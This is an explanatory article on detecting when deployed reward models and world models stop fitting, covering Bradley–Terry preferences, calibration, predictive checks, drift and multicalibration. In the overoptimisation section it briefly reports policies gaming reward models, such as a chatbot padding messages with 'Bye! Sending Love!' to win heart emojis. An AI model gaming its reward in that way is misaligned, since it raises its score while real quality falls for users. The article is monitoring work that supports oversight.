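# Detecting when deployed reward models and world models no longer fit, and what to do next

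## Reward models, world models and how they come to misfit

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its actions. Developers use these models because human grading and real-world trials are slow and expensive. People cannot grade every answer a chatbot produces during training, and a robot cannot try every movement to learn its effects. Engineers fit both models to past data, and the models' predictions can be wrong for several reasons. People or surroundings may change, the AI system may start to produce things unlike anything in the training data, or the model's form may have been unsuited to the task from the start.

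### What a reward model predicts

Most reward models for chatbots come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. First, engineers train a language model to imitate example answers. Second, they sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The language model is the policy, the term for the system that chooses outputs or actions.

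The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper. Write R(s, a) for the score of answer a to prompt s. The probability that a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₀ is then

P(a₁ beats a₀ | s) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both answers changes no forecast. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. A raw score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, but anyone can check the probability against the facts. A reward model read as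 a forecast of which answer a person will prefer is a preference model.

Suppose a reward model gives its higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of winning the comparison, but people in deployment choose that answer 65% of the time. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39 points, and 65% to a lead of about 0.62 points. The model ranks the answers correctly but more than doubles the lead, so the fault is in its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

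Whether that does any harm depends on how the scores are used. A product that only shows users the higher-scoring of two answers makes the same choice with a lead of 1.39 as with a lead of 0.62. The size of the lead does matter when the scores are used to train a policy. Engineers usually train the policy to maximise the score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(lead/β). With β = 1, training on the overconfident model's scores would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 4, compared with about 1.9 for a correct model.

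Not every reward model compares pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained one to predict the probability that a user would give a chatbot's message a heart emoji. Later events can contradict its forecasts too.

### What a world model predicts

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the one-step form of a world model as

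p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next observation o given the history h, meaning all observations and actions so far, and the current action a. Engineers fit it to recorded interactions by making the observations that actually followed as probable as possible. An observation may be a camera image or a line of text. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) has a textual case: a language model receives a task, the history, the current observation and the action just taken in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment made of text, and must write out the observation that comes next.

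An agent can use such a model to plan, by comparing the predicted results of several courses of action, or to practise, by learning from simulated experience. Both uses require the ability to chain predictions, which the survey *World Models* (2026) lists among the properties that distinguish a world model from an ordinary predictor. Small errors compound along the chain. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a 50-step plan would be free of errors about 60% of the time.

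A world model can predict old data well and still be a poor guide to decisions. Some world models predict only a compressed summary of the observation, and Zhu notes that a summary that never changes is perfectly predictable but useless for decisions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that a predictor fitted to logged actions may be wrong about what an action would cause if the agent chose it afresh. Suppose drivers in the logs brake hard mostly on ice. If the logs don't record the road surface, a model fitted to them will associate hard braking with skidding, and a planner that relies on the model may avoid braking hard on a dry road.

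### Misspecification, estimation error, drift and overoptimisation

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. It is well-specified if the true distribution belongs to the family, and misspecified otherwise. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) adds that we should expect a model to be well-specified in very few situations. The classic treatment is Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models", in Econometrica (1982). Fitting a misspecified model still leads towards the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one, as Geyer explains in *5601 Notes* (2003). *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls this value pseudo-true and measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the data and the model's. More data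 brings the fit closer to the pseudo-true value but does not reduce the gap between that value's distribution and the true one.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time, because a different quality decides each comparison. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. More data with the same proportions will not change this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles as one way human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. Differences between annotators are another, and recovering their mix of preferences requires rankings of three or more answers rather than just pairwise choices.

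Language models, which developers often use as cheap substitutes for human judges, have the same problem. If all their inconsistencies were noise around a single ranking, a model that chose A over B and B over C at least half the time each would choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule for every combination of model and dataset in the study.

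Estimation error comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as data accumulates. If 65% of a population prefers an answer, about one in eight samples of 20 people will show 80% or more preferring it. A reward model fitted to such a sample would produce the running example's numbers even if its form were correct. With 2,000 people, the chance of a sample this skewed is negligible.

Drift is a change after training in the inputs, the environment or people's preferences. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. The relation the model should learn can change, as when users who liked long answers come to prefer short ones, or the mix of inputs can change, as when homework questions increase at the start of the school year. The paper treats corrupted data as a separate problem. If a logging bug swapped the two answers in a quarter of the records, a model with 80% accuracy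 would appear to have 65%, and retraining on those records would damage a sound model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's batch. On the next three batches, from October to December, agreement was between 56% and 58%, where chance would give 50%. Meta was also replacing the chat model during those months, so the fall combines drift in the world with changes in the system's own answers. Individuals also change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tested models of single participants on those participants' answers in later sessions, and for one group the models got worse over time in three of four settings.

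Overoptimisation can occur even when people haven't changed. It happens when a policy is trained so hard on a reward model that the score rises while real quality falls. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user traffic, whereas successful versions had won 50% to 65%. In a live test, active users' engagement with it fell by 2.9%. Han and colleagues saw a clearer example when they rewarded their policy for heart emojis and it began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

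Ackermann and colleagues connect overoptimisation to misspecification. They think the true human reward generally lies outside the model family, so no parameter setting matches human judgement everywhere. They fit the reward model to answers from the starting policy, and even with unlimited data it is only the best approximation for answers of that sort. Once the policy writes differently, other parameter values would approximate human judgement better. If one setting did match human judgement everywhere, it would remain the best wherever the policy went, and unlimited, varied data would find it.

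### Two ways to deploy a reward model

Some reward models run inside the product. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that generate several candidate answers and return the one with the highest score. Other reward models are used only in training, where their mistakes affect the policy that the developer releases. The product logs no scores from these models, so to monitor one, somebody has to run it again on the released policy's answers.

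Developers may also use the same reward model to decide what to release. Han and colleagues compared average predicted scores on 10,000 fixed prompts with the actual change in heart reactions for ten candidate chatbots, and found a strong correlation of 0.95. However, none of the ten had trained directly on the score, and a policy that had would be a harder test.

In either kind of deployment, the policy changes the data that the reward model scores. When sixteen answers are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score from an imperfect reward model means choosing the one with the largest error in its favour. Training repeats this thousands of times and moves the policy towards such answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward model's error in deployment in terms of its error on the training data and a coefficient for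 how far the policy has moved from that data, so a small training error guarantees little when the coefficient is large. World models have a similar weakness, since a planner that searches for attractive outcomes will tend to find cases where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

The damage can be avoided. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a reward through training on 25,600 answers per run from the changing policy. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.074, about half that of the comparison method, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. However, those tasks had an answer key, which most of what people want from a chatbot lacks.

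### What arrives after release, and what it costs

An audit label is a fresh human judgement on a randomly chosen item from deployment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between ten seconds and five minutes, with fewer than 20 annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per pair, compared with one or two cents for a pair that language models write and label. At these prices, 400 audit labels cost $40 to $620. That many labels are enough to estimate the running example's 65% to within about five points either way, which rules out 80%, but all 400 must be comparisons that the reward model rates near 80%. Detecting a fault that affects only one language or one kind of request requires a separate sample.

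Audit labels are also noisy. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against one randomly picked annotator per pair, training seemed to help little, raising the accuracy of the best model that scores each answer separately from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same kind of model went from 66.8% to 71.0%. But three annotators cost three times as much as one, and keeping only the unanimous pairs discards the cases on which people differ. Paid annotators also may not want what users want, which is why Han and colleagues turned to emojis.

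User ratings cost nothing to collect, but they are scarce and skewed. About 0.1% of messages in Han and colleagues' data received a heart, and users rated 0.6% of turns in a coding assistant that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts from the observation that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, so the raw average doesn't represent users as a whole. If users who disagree with the reward model's favourite are a little over twice as likely to record their choice as users who agree, a true agreement rate of 80% will show up as 65%. The 65% in the running example therefore counts against the model only if it comes from a random sample.

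A world model receives the next observation automatically, one step later, and the system only has to store it. That observation shows only the result of the action the agent took. The results of the actions the planner rejected stay unknown, so if the model wrongly predicts a bad outcome for some action, the error can persist indefinitely.

Some outcomes arrive late, which delays the detection of faults. A fault that begins today cannot appear in 90-day outcomes for 90 days, so if monitoring relies on those outcomes, the detection delay (the time between the start of a fault and the alarm) is at least that long. For health care, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes using readmission within 30 days as a substitute for 90-day outcomes, which saves two months but adds the risk that the substitute does not match the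 real outcome. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) allows in its formal set-up for labels that never arrive.

Researchers disagree about how to detect that a reward model or world model no longer fits. Some compare the model's predictions with what people chose or what happened next. Others think the agent should test its own model and hand back control when the test fails. A third group monitors the system's behaviour and its users' complaints without assessing the model's fit, and a fourth looks for signals that need no new human labels, such as a shift in the inputs or in the scores. They also disagree about whether a trustworthy alarm needs labels at all and which harmful errors each kind of check misses. A further dispute is whether the agent, its developer or somebody outside should respond to an alarm and have the power to switch to a fallback, meaning a simpler or earlier system,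 or a human, that takes over.

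## Comparing data simulated from the model with data from deployment

A model that assigns probabilities to outcomes can also generate outcomes. A preference model can simulate votes between answers, and a world model can simulate a run of camera images. If the simulated data differ from the real votes or images collected in deployment, the difference points to what the model gets wrong. Statisticians call this approach model criticism and each comparison a predictive check.

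### Every model is wrong somewhere

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that fitting a model and criticising it are separate jobs that need separate tools. Bayesian fitting starts from a prior, which gives each parameter setting a probability before anyone sees the data, and updates it to a posterior, which gives the probabilities afterwards. The posterior only compares settings within the model family. Box therefore held that it cannot reveal a lack of fit, as Covington and Miller (2025) recount in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, and he turned to the data that the model predicts. In the cycle where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, for example, the posterior of a Bradley–Terry model becomes more certain with each vote that the three answers have equal scores, although no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. Box recommended repeatedly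 fitting the model, checking it and improving it.

Box simulated data from the prior. Donald Rubin gave the posterior version of this check its modern form in 1984. It simulates data from the posterior, so the simulated data reflect the fitted model. Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended it in 1996 to comparisons that involve parameters as well as data, and to visual comparisons using graphs. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi later gave the practice a philosophical basis. They argue that analysts who already know a model is false have little use for the probability that it is true, and should instead work out what the model implies, as a scientist does with a theory, and look for implications that the data contradict.

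Comparing simulated data with deployment data can show a developer which features of the data the model gets wrong, and by how much. Testing whether the model is exactly right is less useful, because it isn't, and almost any good test will reject it given enough votes. A reward model that overrates long answers needs a different repair from one that misjudges answers in Hindi, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. Comparing two reward models won't reveal a fault they share. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes seriously flawed models as "unavoidable steps along the way" to useful ones, so finding a flaw is an ordinary part of the work.

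### The posterior predictive check, step by step

Write y for the observed data, θ for the model's parameters and T for the test quantity, the feature of the data that the check compares. The check then has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter setting θ from the posterior p(θ | y).
2. Use that setting to simulate a data set yʳᵉᵖ of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute T(yʳᵉᵖ).
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and see where the observed value T(y) falls among the simulated ones.

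The p-value is the share of simulated data sets in which the test quantity is at least as large as in the real data:

p = P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

A value of p near 0 means that the model almost never produces a T as large as the observed one, and a value near 1 means that it almost never produces one as small. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) uses 2 × min(p, 1 − p) to detect both cases. None of these values is the probability that the model is true.

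The choice of T determines what the check can find. Covington and Miller discuss a textbook example, Simon Newcomb's 66 speed-of-light measurements from 1882, two of which are far too low. Data simulated from a bell curve fitted to these measurements almost never have such a low minimum, so using the minimum as T reveals the misfit. But someone apparently chose the minimum after looking at the data, and it would otherwise have been hard to know whether to try the minimum, the maximum or something else.

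Some test quantities cannot reveal a poor fit. In another of their examples, the data are 100 yes/no outcomes, each of which has an 80% probability of copying the one before it, while the model treats all outcomes as independent. Checking the number of yeses doesn't expose the error, because the fitted model reproduces whatever number occurred. Checking the number of switches between yes and no does, because it is far lower than the model predicts. The same problem arises with Bradley–Terry models. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists among the model's defining properties that the items' total numbers of wins contain all the information in the data about the scores. The maximum-likelihood fit matches those totals exactly, so a check on total wins will pass however badly the model predicts individual pairings.

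### Using the same data twice

The posterior predictive check uses the same observed data both to fit the model and to judge it. This makes the check too lenient, because fitting has already pulled the simulations towards the data. For example, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model, which forces the variance of a count to equal its mean, to counts whose variance was about 200 times the mean. With the average count as the test quantity, the check's chance of detecting the misfit (its power) was near zero.

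To fix this, Li and Huggins split the data, fit the model to one part and compare its simulations with the other. In the same experiment this raised the power to about 90%, and it stayed there as they added more data. When the data vary less than the model predicts, the single split has almost no power with this test quantity. They therefore propose a second version that divides the data into many subsets, runs a split check in each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model is right. With 5,000 observations, their recommended setting gives 64 subsets of about 78. This version caught all but the slightest misfit in their simulations, but it needs a lot of data. They say that missing slight misfits can be an advantage, since small deviations are almost inevitable.

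Covington and Miller object that splitting wastes data and still leaves the analyst to invent test quantities. Their uniform parametrization checks rewrite every random part of the model in terms of random numbers between 0 and 1, called u-values. If the model gives its favourite an 80% chance of winning a vote, the method draws a number between 0.2 and 1 when the favourite wins, and between 0 and 0.2 when it loses. If the model is right, these numbers are uniform, independent of each other and unrelated to anything the model assumes is irrelevant. In the running example, people choose the favourite only 65% of the time, so 35% of the numbers would fall below 0.2 instead of 20%.

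The same few tests then work for any model. In one example, Covington and Miller modelled 8,730 survey answers from 1,760 adolescents about whether they smoked regularly. Their first model ignored the date of the survey, the respondent's sex and whether the parents smoked. The u-values depended strongly on the date and on parental smoking but not on sex, and adding date and parental smoking to the model removed the dependence. A further test showed that the assumed spread of individual tendencies was wrong, and a model with two kinds of adolescent fixed this. The tests don't always show which part of a model is at fault, because a fault in one part can disturb the u-values of another. With the speed-of-light data and the yes/no outcomes, a very badly chosen prior led every test to reject the model.

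Statisticians disagree about how much the leniency matters. Covington and Miller want a p-value that falls below 5% in 5% of cases when the model is right, and they acknowledge that others, including Gelman, don't require this. Their standard seems better for an alarm on a deployed system, because whoever sets the alarm has to know how often it will go off when the model is right.

Votes collected after release played no role in training, so checking the model against them does not use the same data twice. However, a failed check on new votes may reflect drift as well as a badly chosen form. Li and Huggins describe ways of splitting a time series that can help separate these causes. Fitting to the earlier votes and checking on the later ones tests the model under drift. Fitting and checking on interleaved stretches from the whole period mostly removes the effect of drift, so a model that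 fails both checks probably has the wrong form. They also distinguish two splits for grouped data. Holding out all the votes of some users tests whether the model carries over to new users, while holding out some of each user's votes tests how well it describes users whose other votes it was fitted to.

### Checking a preference model

Most reward models are single neural networks with one set of trained weights and no posterior. The simplest substitute for a posterior is to treat those weights as fixed. The developer keeps the logged prompts and answers and simulates a vote for each comparison, using the probability that the reward model predicts. The posterior in the formula for p is then a single point, so the integral disappears. This checks the deployed network itself, including any error caused by too little training data. To separate out that error, the developer can train several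 networks on resampled data and draw one at random for each simulation, as a rough substitute for the posterior.

Take 400 audit labels on comparisons where the model gives its favourite an 80% chance. The simulated data sets contain about 320 wins for the favourite, with a standard deviation of 8. A real count of 260, which is 65%, is 7.5 standard deviations too low. This test quantity measures calibration. Others look for particular faults:

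- For length, count how often the longer answer wins.
- For flattery, count how often people choose the answer that praises them or agrees with an opinion they have stated.
- For language and user group, repeat any of these counts separately for Hindi prompts, say, or for new users.

A test quantity can be as narrow as how often an answer that mentions goblins wins.

A person or another language model has to mark which answers flatter. Marking mistakes weaken this check but don't cause false alarms, provided the marker doesn't see the votes, because the simulated and real votes are on the same marked answers. Correlated votes are a bigger problem because they can cause false alarms. If 20 people cast 20 votes each, one person's taste affects 20 of the 400 votes, and simulations that treat the votes as independent will vary too little. The check will then flag a sound model.

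Counting wins separately for each language can reveal errors that cancel in the total. Suppose the model predicts that the longer answer wins 60% of the time in every language, and it wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, so the overall check passes. But it won 500 of 800 comparisons in English, where the model predicts 480, and 100 of 200 in Hindi, where the model predicts 120. Only about 0.3% of simulated data sets have so few wins in Hindi, which gives a p-value of 0.3%. However, a developer who tries many test quantities will find some small p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard safeguard, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 24 test quantities and a 5% rate overall, each p-value must be below about 0.2%, so the Hindi result is not statistically significant. With four times as many Hindi comparisons and the same proportion of wins, the p-value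 would be far below that threshold.

World models need less adaptation because they are built to simulate observations. An engineer can give one the actions from a deployment log, have it generate observations, and compare these with the logged ones, for instance on how often a robot's gripper drops an object. The comparison should cover whole sequences as well as single steps, because a model can predict the right number of dropped objects and still miss that drops come in runs, just as the independent model of yes/no outcomes got the total right but the number of switches wrong.

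### What Bradley–Terry implies about three answers

The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong prediction whenever people compare three answers with one another. Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good the condition that odds multiply:

odds(A beats C) = odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C).

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each has odds of 7 to 3, and the model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, a probability of about 84.5%. In 200 comparisons of A with C, the model predicts about 169 wins for A, with a standard deviation of about 5. If A wins only 110, the model is wrong. The 70% figures are also estimates, but even if each comes from only 200 comparisons, the gap is still nearly six standard errors.

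A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so these data contain no cycle and a plain ranking describes them well. Bradley–Terry fails because it also constrains the sizes of these advantages.

The example also shows how using the same data to fit and check a model can hide a poor fit. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 600 votes predicts 58.5% for each of the first two pairings and 66.5% for A against C. That gives 133 predicted wins for A over C, which shrinks the gap between predicted and observed wins from 59 to 23. The model's predicted totals match the observed totals exactly, with 250 wins for A, 200 for B and 150 for C.

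Such a test needs comparisons of all three pairs in a trio. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests have no power unless the data include every pair in at least one inconsistent trio. This is a serious limit for reward models, because preference data often contain only two answers per prompt, and any win rate between two answers is consistent with Bradley–Terry. To test the assumption for answers to one prompt, a developer has to deliberately collect enough votes on each pair among three or more answers.

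### Formal tests and what they found

The classical test, published by Kendall and Smith in 1940, counts the trios of items in which majority preferences form a cycle. Singh and Davidov's test instead adds up the squared gaps between observed and fitted results over all pairs. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two inconsistent trios, the classical test detected the misfit in 7.8% of runs and theirs detected it in 81.8%. Part of the gain comes from using the margin of victory as well as the winner.

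They also compared their general test with one aimed at three specific trios. The targeted test detected a weak misfit 71% of the time when it was aimed at the right trios, against 37% for the general test. But when it was aimed at the wrong trios, it detected a strong misfit only 35% of the time, while the general test almost always detected it. A developer who suspects a particular fault should therefore test for it directly, but also keep a general test running.

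Singh and Davidov rejected the assumption that each team has a single strength in all nine seasons of NBA basketball they examined. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, tested wins and losses alone. To set the alarm threshold, they simulated many data sets from Bradley–Terry models, each with as many comparisons as the real data, and took the value that 95% of the simulations stayed below. This is a predictive check that uses random team strengths instead of draws from a posterior. Results from international cricket between 1999 and 2017 failed the test over most periods, partly because the model leaves out home advantage. American football results fitted much better over a few seasons but failed over longer periods, probably because team strengths change. Pooling preference votes over many months could make a reward model fail such a test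 for the same reason, even if its form suits any single month.

The largest set of public votes on AI answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. Its ranking gives each chatbot one Bradley–Terry score and, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, relies on transitivity to rank chatbots that were never compared directly. By September 2024 the data covered 129 chatbots but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). That paper shows the observed win and tie rates for 25 chatbots beside the rates that several models predict, which is in effect a predictive check by eye. The tie rate is a useful test quantity here because the original Bradley–Terry model cannot produce ties.

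Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more consequential misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. When two chatbots are versions of the same model, the log-odds of one beating the other are 1.37 times what their scores imply, which turns a predicted win rate of 60% into about 64%. The factor is 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for models from the same company. The researchers' explanation, drawn from choice theory, is that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Developers care most about comparisons between versions, since they release a new version if it beats the old one.

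Outright cycles are harder to establish. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) names three older chatbots in the Arena data (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy) whose observed win rates form a cycle, violating even the weakest form of transitivity. But a true ranking can look like a cycle when few people have voted on a pair. The source of the votes also matters. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which describes a platform that collects votes inside real apps, reports that its data look more transitive than Chatbot Arena's and that Bradley–Terry is likely to be more reliable there.

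None of these results carries over directly to a reward model, because Arena gives each chatbot one score for all prompts, while a reward model scores each answer to each prompt separately. If one chatbot is better at poetry and another at code, a single score per chatbot may fail even if Bradley–Terry holds within each prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment where language models judged menus of three answers. When they pooled the choices over prompts, a near-copy of an answer took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. This pattern was weaker within a single prompt.

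### Letting a language model propose the test quantities

Inventing test quantities takes knowledge of both the model and the subject. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write them as short computer programs. GPT-4 Turbo received a description of the data and the code of a statistical model, but not the data themselves. The system then ran each program on simulated and real data and computed a p-value. It used these p-values, with a Bonferroni correction, rather than the language model's judgment to determine which differences were significant.

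That division of labour prevented many false findings. In one trial the researchers omitted the floor of the house from a model of radon gas levels and added irrelevant variables to the data. When a language model looked for discrepancies without a statistical test, the revisions often added every variable, relevant or not. CriticAL reduced 20 criticisms to five significant ones, four of which identified the floor. In a larger trial with simulated data, its false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level, and it detected more real faults than checks of the mean and variance did. That is a weak comparison, though, because an experienced statistician would have checked more than those two quantities.

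Li and colleagues also applied CriticAL to published statistical models and had a language model revise them in response to the criticisms. The revised model predicted better than the original, by more than two standard errors, in 82% of cases. Many of the successes came from "sliced statistics", which are computed separately for parts of the data, such as basements and first floors. Slicing preference votes by language or user group is the same technique. CriticAL also missed some problems because it was not given the data. For example, it gave no useful criticism of a model that predicted negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative.

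Li and colleagues tested only Bayesian models, most of them small compared with a reward model. Their method requires only simulated data and a symbolic description of the model. Simulated data are easy to get from a reward model, but the description is a problem because a neural network's code shows little about which answers it favours. The language model would have to rely on general knowledge of how reward models go wrong, so it would probably suggest well-documented faults, such as favouring long or flattering answers, before one that nobody has described.

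In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) fit the same model twice instead of using test quantities. The first fit is the usual posterior, which with enough data settles on a single parameter setting. The second is the mixture of settings that predicts best. The two fits converge if the model is right. If a mixture keeps predicting better, no single setting is adequate, as could happen when two groups of users want different things from a chatbot. The formal test requires refitting the model to many simulated data sets. That took too much computation for their main application, mapping underground rock from the travel times of seismic waves, so they compared the two fits by eye. Retraining a large reward model hundreds of times would be impractical for the same reason.

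## Testing whether a reward model's probabilities match people's choices

Counting wins among comparisons that a model rates at 80% gives one point on a curve. Repeating the count at 60%, 70% and 95% gives more, and together they show whether the model's probabilities match people's choices at each level of confidence. For a comparison x, write f(x) for the predicted probability that the first answer wins, and Y = 1 if it does. The model is calibrated if

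P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p.

A reward model is calibrated if, among all comparisons where it gives the first answer an 80% chance of winning, people choose that answer 80% of the time. A single vote can't show whether an 80% forecast is right, so engineers group similar predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots the observed win rate in each bin against the average predicted probability, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. In the running example, one bin has a predicted win rate of 80% and an observed rate of 65%, which puts it 15 percentage points below the diagonal.

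The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |observedₘ − predictedₘ|.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled comparisons. In 500 of them, the model gives its preferred response a 60% chance of being chosen on average, and people choose that response 58% of the time. In another 200, the model predicts 80% on average and people choose its preferred response 65% of the time. In the remaining 300, it predicts 95% and people choose that response 85% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.07.

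Chance alone produces gaps too. With 200 labels spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.05. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) argues for a pass-or-fail test with a known false-alarm rate, because someone would otherwise have to decide whether a score is good enough.

For one bin, the test is to count wins, as in the previous section. If the model predicts an 80% chance for the favourite in each of 200 audit labels, the favourite should win about 160, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.7. The running example's 130 wins are 5.3 standard errors below that. If the model were calibrated, a count this low would occur in about one in two million samples of this size.

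### Accurate, calibrated and informative are different things

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which people choose the higher-scoring answer. The running example's model picks the right favourite but gives it the wrong probability. A model can also be well calibrated but have low accuracy, for example if it predicts 55% for every favourite and is right 55% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that adding noise to a reward model's training labels lowered its calibration error on RewardBench, a public test set. The noisy labels probably made an overconfident model's predictions less extreme.

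If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, the first one wins half the time, so a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answer is better. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports ECE but compares reward models using proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. One of these is the Brier score, the average of (f(x) − Y)², where lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, while a model that gives the likelier answer in each pair an 80% chance and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16.

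In the running example, the expected score is 0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.8² = 0.25. The overconfident model usually picks the right answer, but it scores no better than always forecasting 50%. Lowering its forecasts to 65% would improve the score to about 0.23. A forecaster can also pass calibration tests without knowing anything about the outcomes, a problem covered later under harmful errors.

### Errors that cancel, and multicalibration

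Errors in different groups can cancel, as in the earlier example of English and Hindi votes. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a perfectly calibrated model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Suppose a preference model predicts an 80% chance that people will choose the response it rates higher in each of 10,000 comparisons. They do so in 85% of the 8,000 comparisons on everyday topics but only 60% of the 2,000 on medical questions. The overall rate is 80%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect even though the medical predictions are 20 points too high.

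Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018 to deal with this. It requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap, so a comparison can count as medical, as Hindi and as one where the longer answer is the favourite. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) writes the condition for each group g and each band of predictions I, such as 75% to 85%, as

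|E[(Y − f(X)) · g(X) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]| ≤ α · τ_g, with τ_g² = E[g(X) · f(X) · (1 − f(X))].

Here g(X) is 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 for the rest, 1{f(X) ∈ I} does the same for the band, and α is the tolerance. The factor τ_g allows for chance variation. To meet the condition, an algorithm searches for a group and band where the errors don't average out, shifts those predictions, and searches again. Each substantial correction reduces the squared error, so the process ends.

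CaLLM, the method in that paper, applies this to language models that judge which of two answers a person will prefer. It uses each known bias to define a group of comparisons. For example, a judge that favours long answers is overconfident when it picks the longer one, so those comparisons form a group. Across five sets of human preferences, CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for the judge's liking for answers from its own model family. A single correction fitted to all comparisons, also with human labels, did worse in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points.

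CaLLM did this without being given the groups. It used a numerical summary of the difference between the two answers, along with the judge's confidence, to look for patterns in the errors. Providing the groups as well cut the remaining length error by about a third on average, so it helps to specify any group a developer already suspects.

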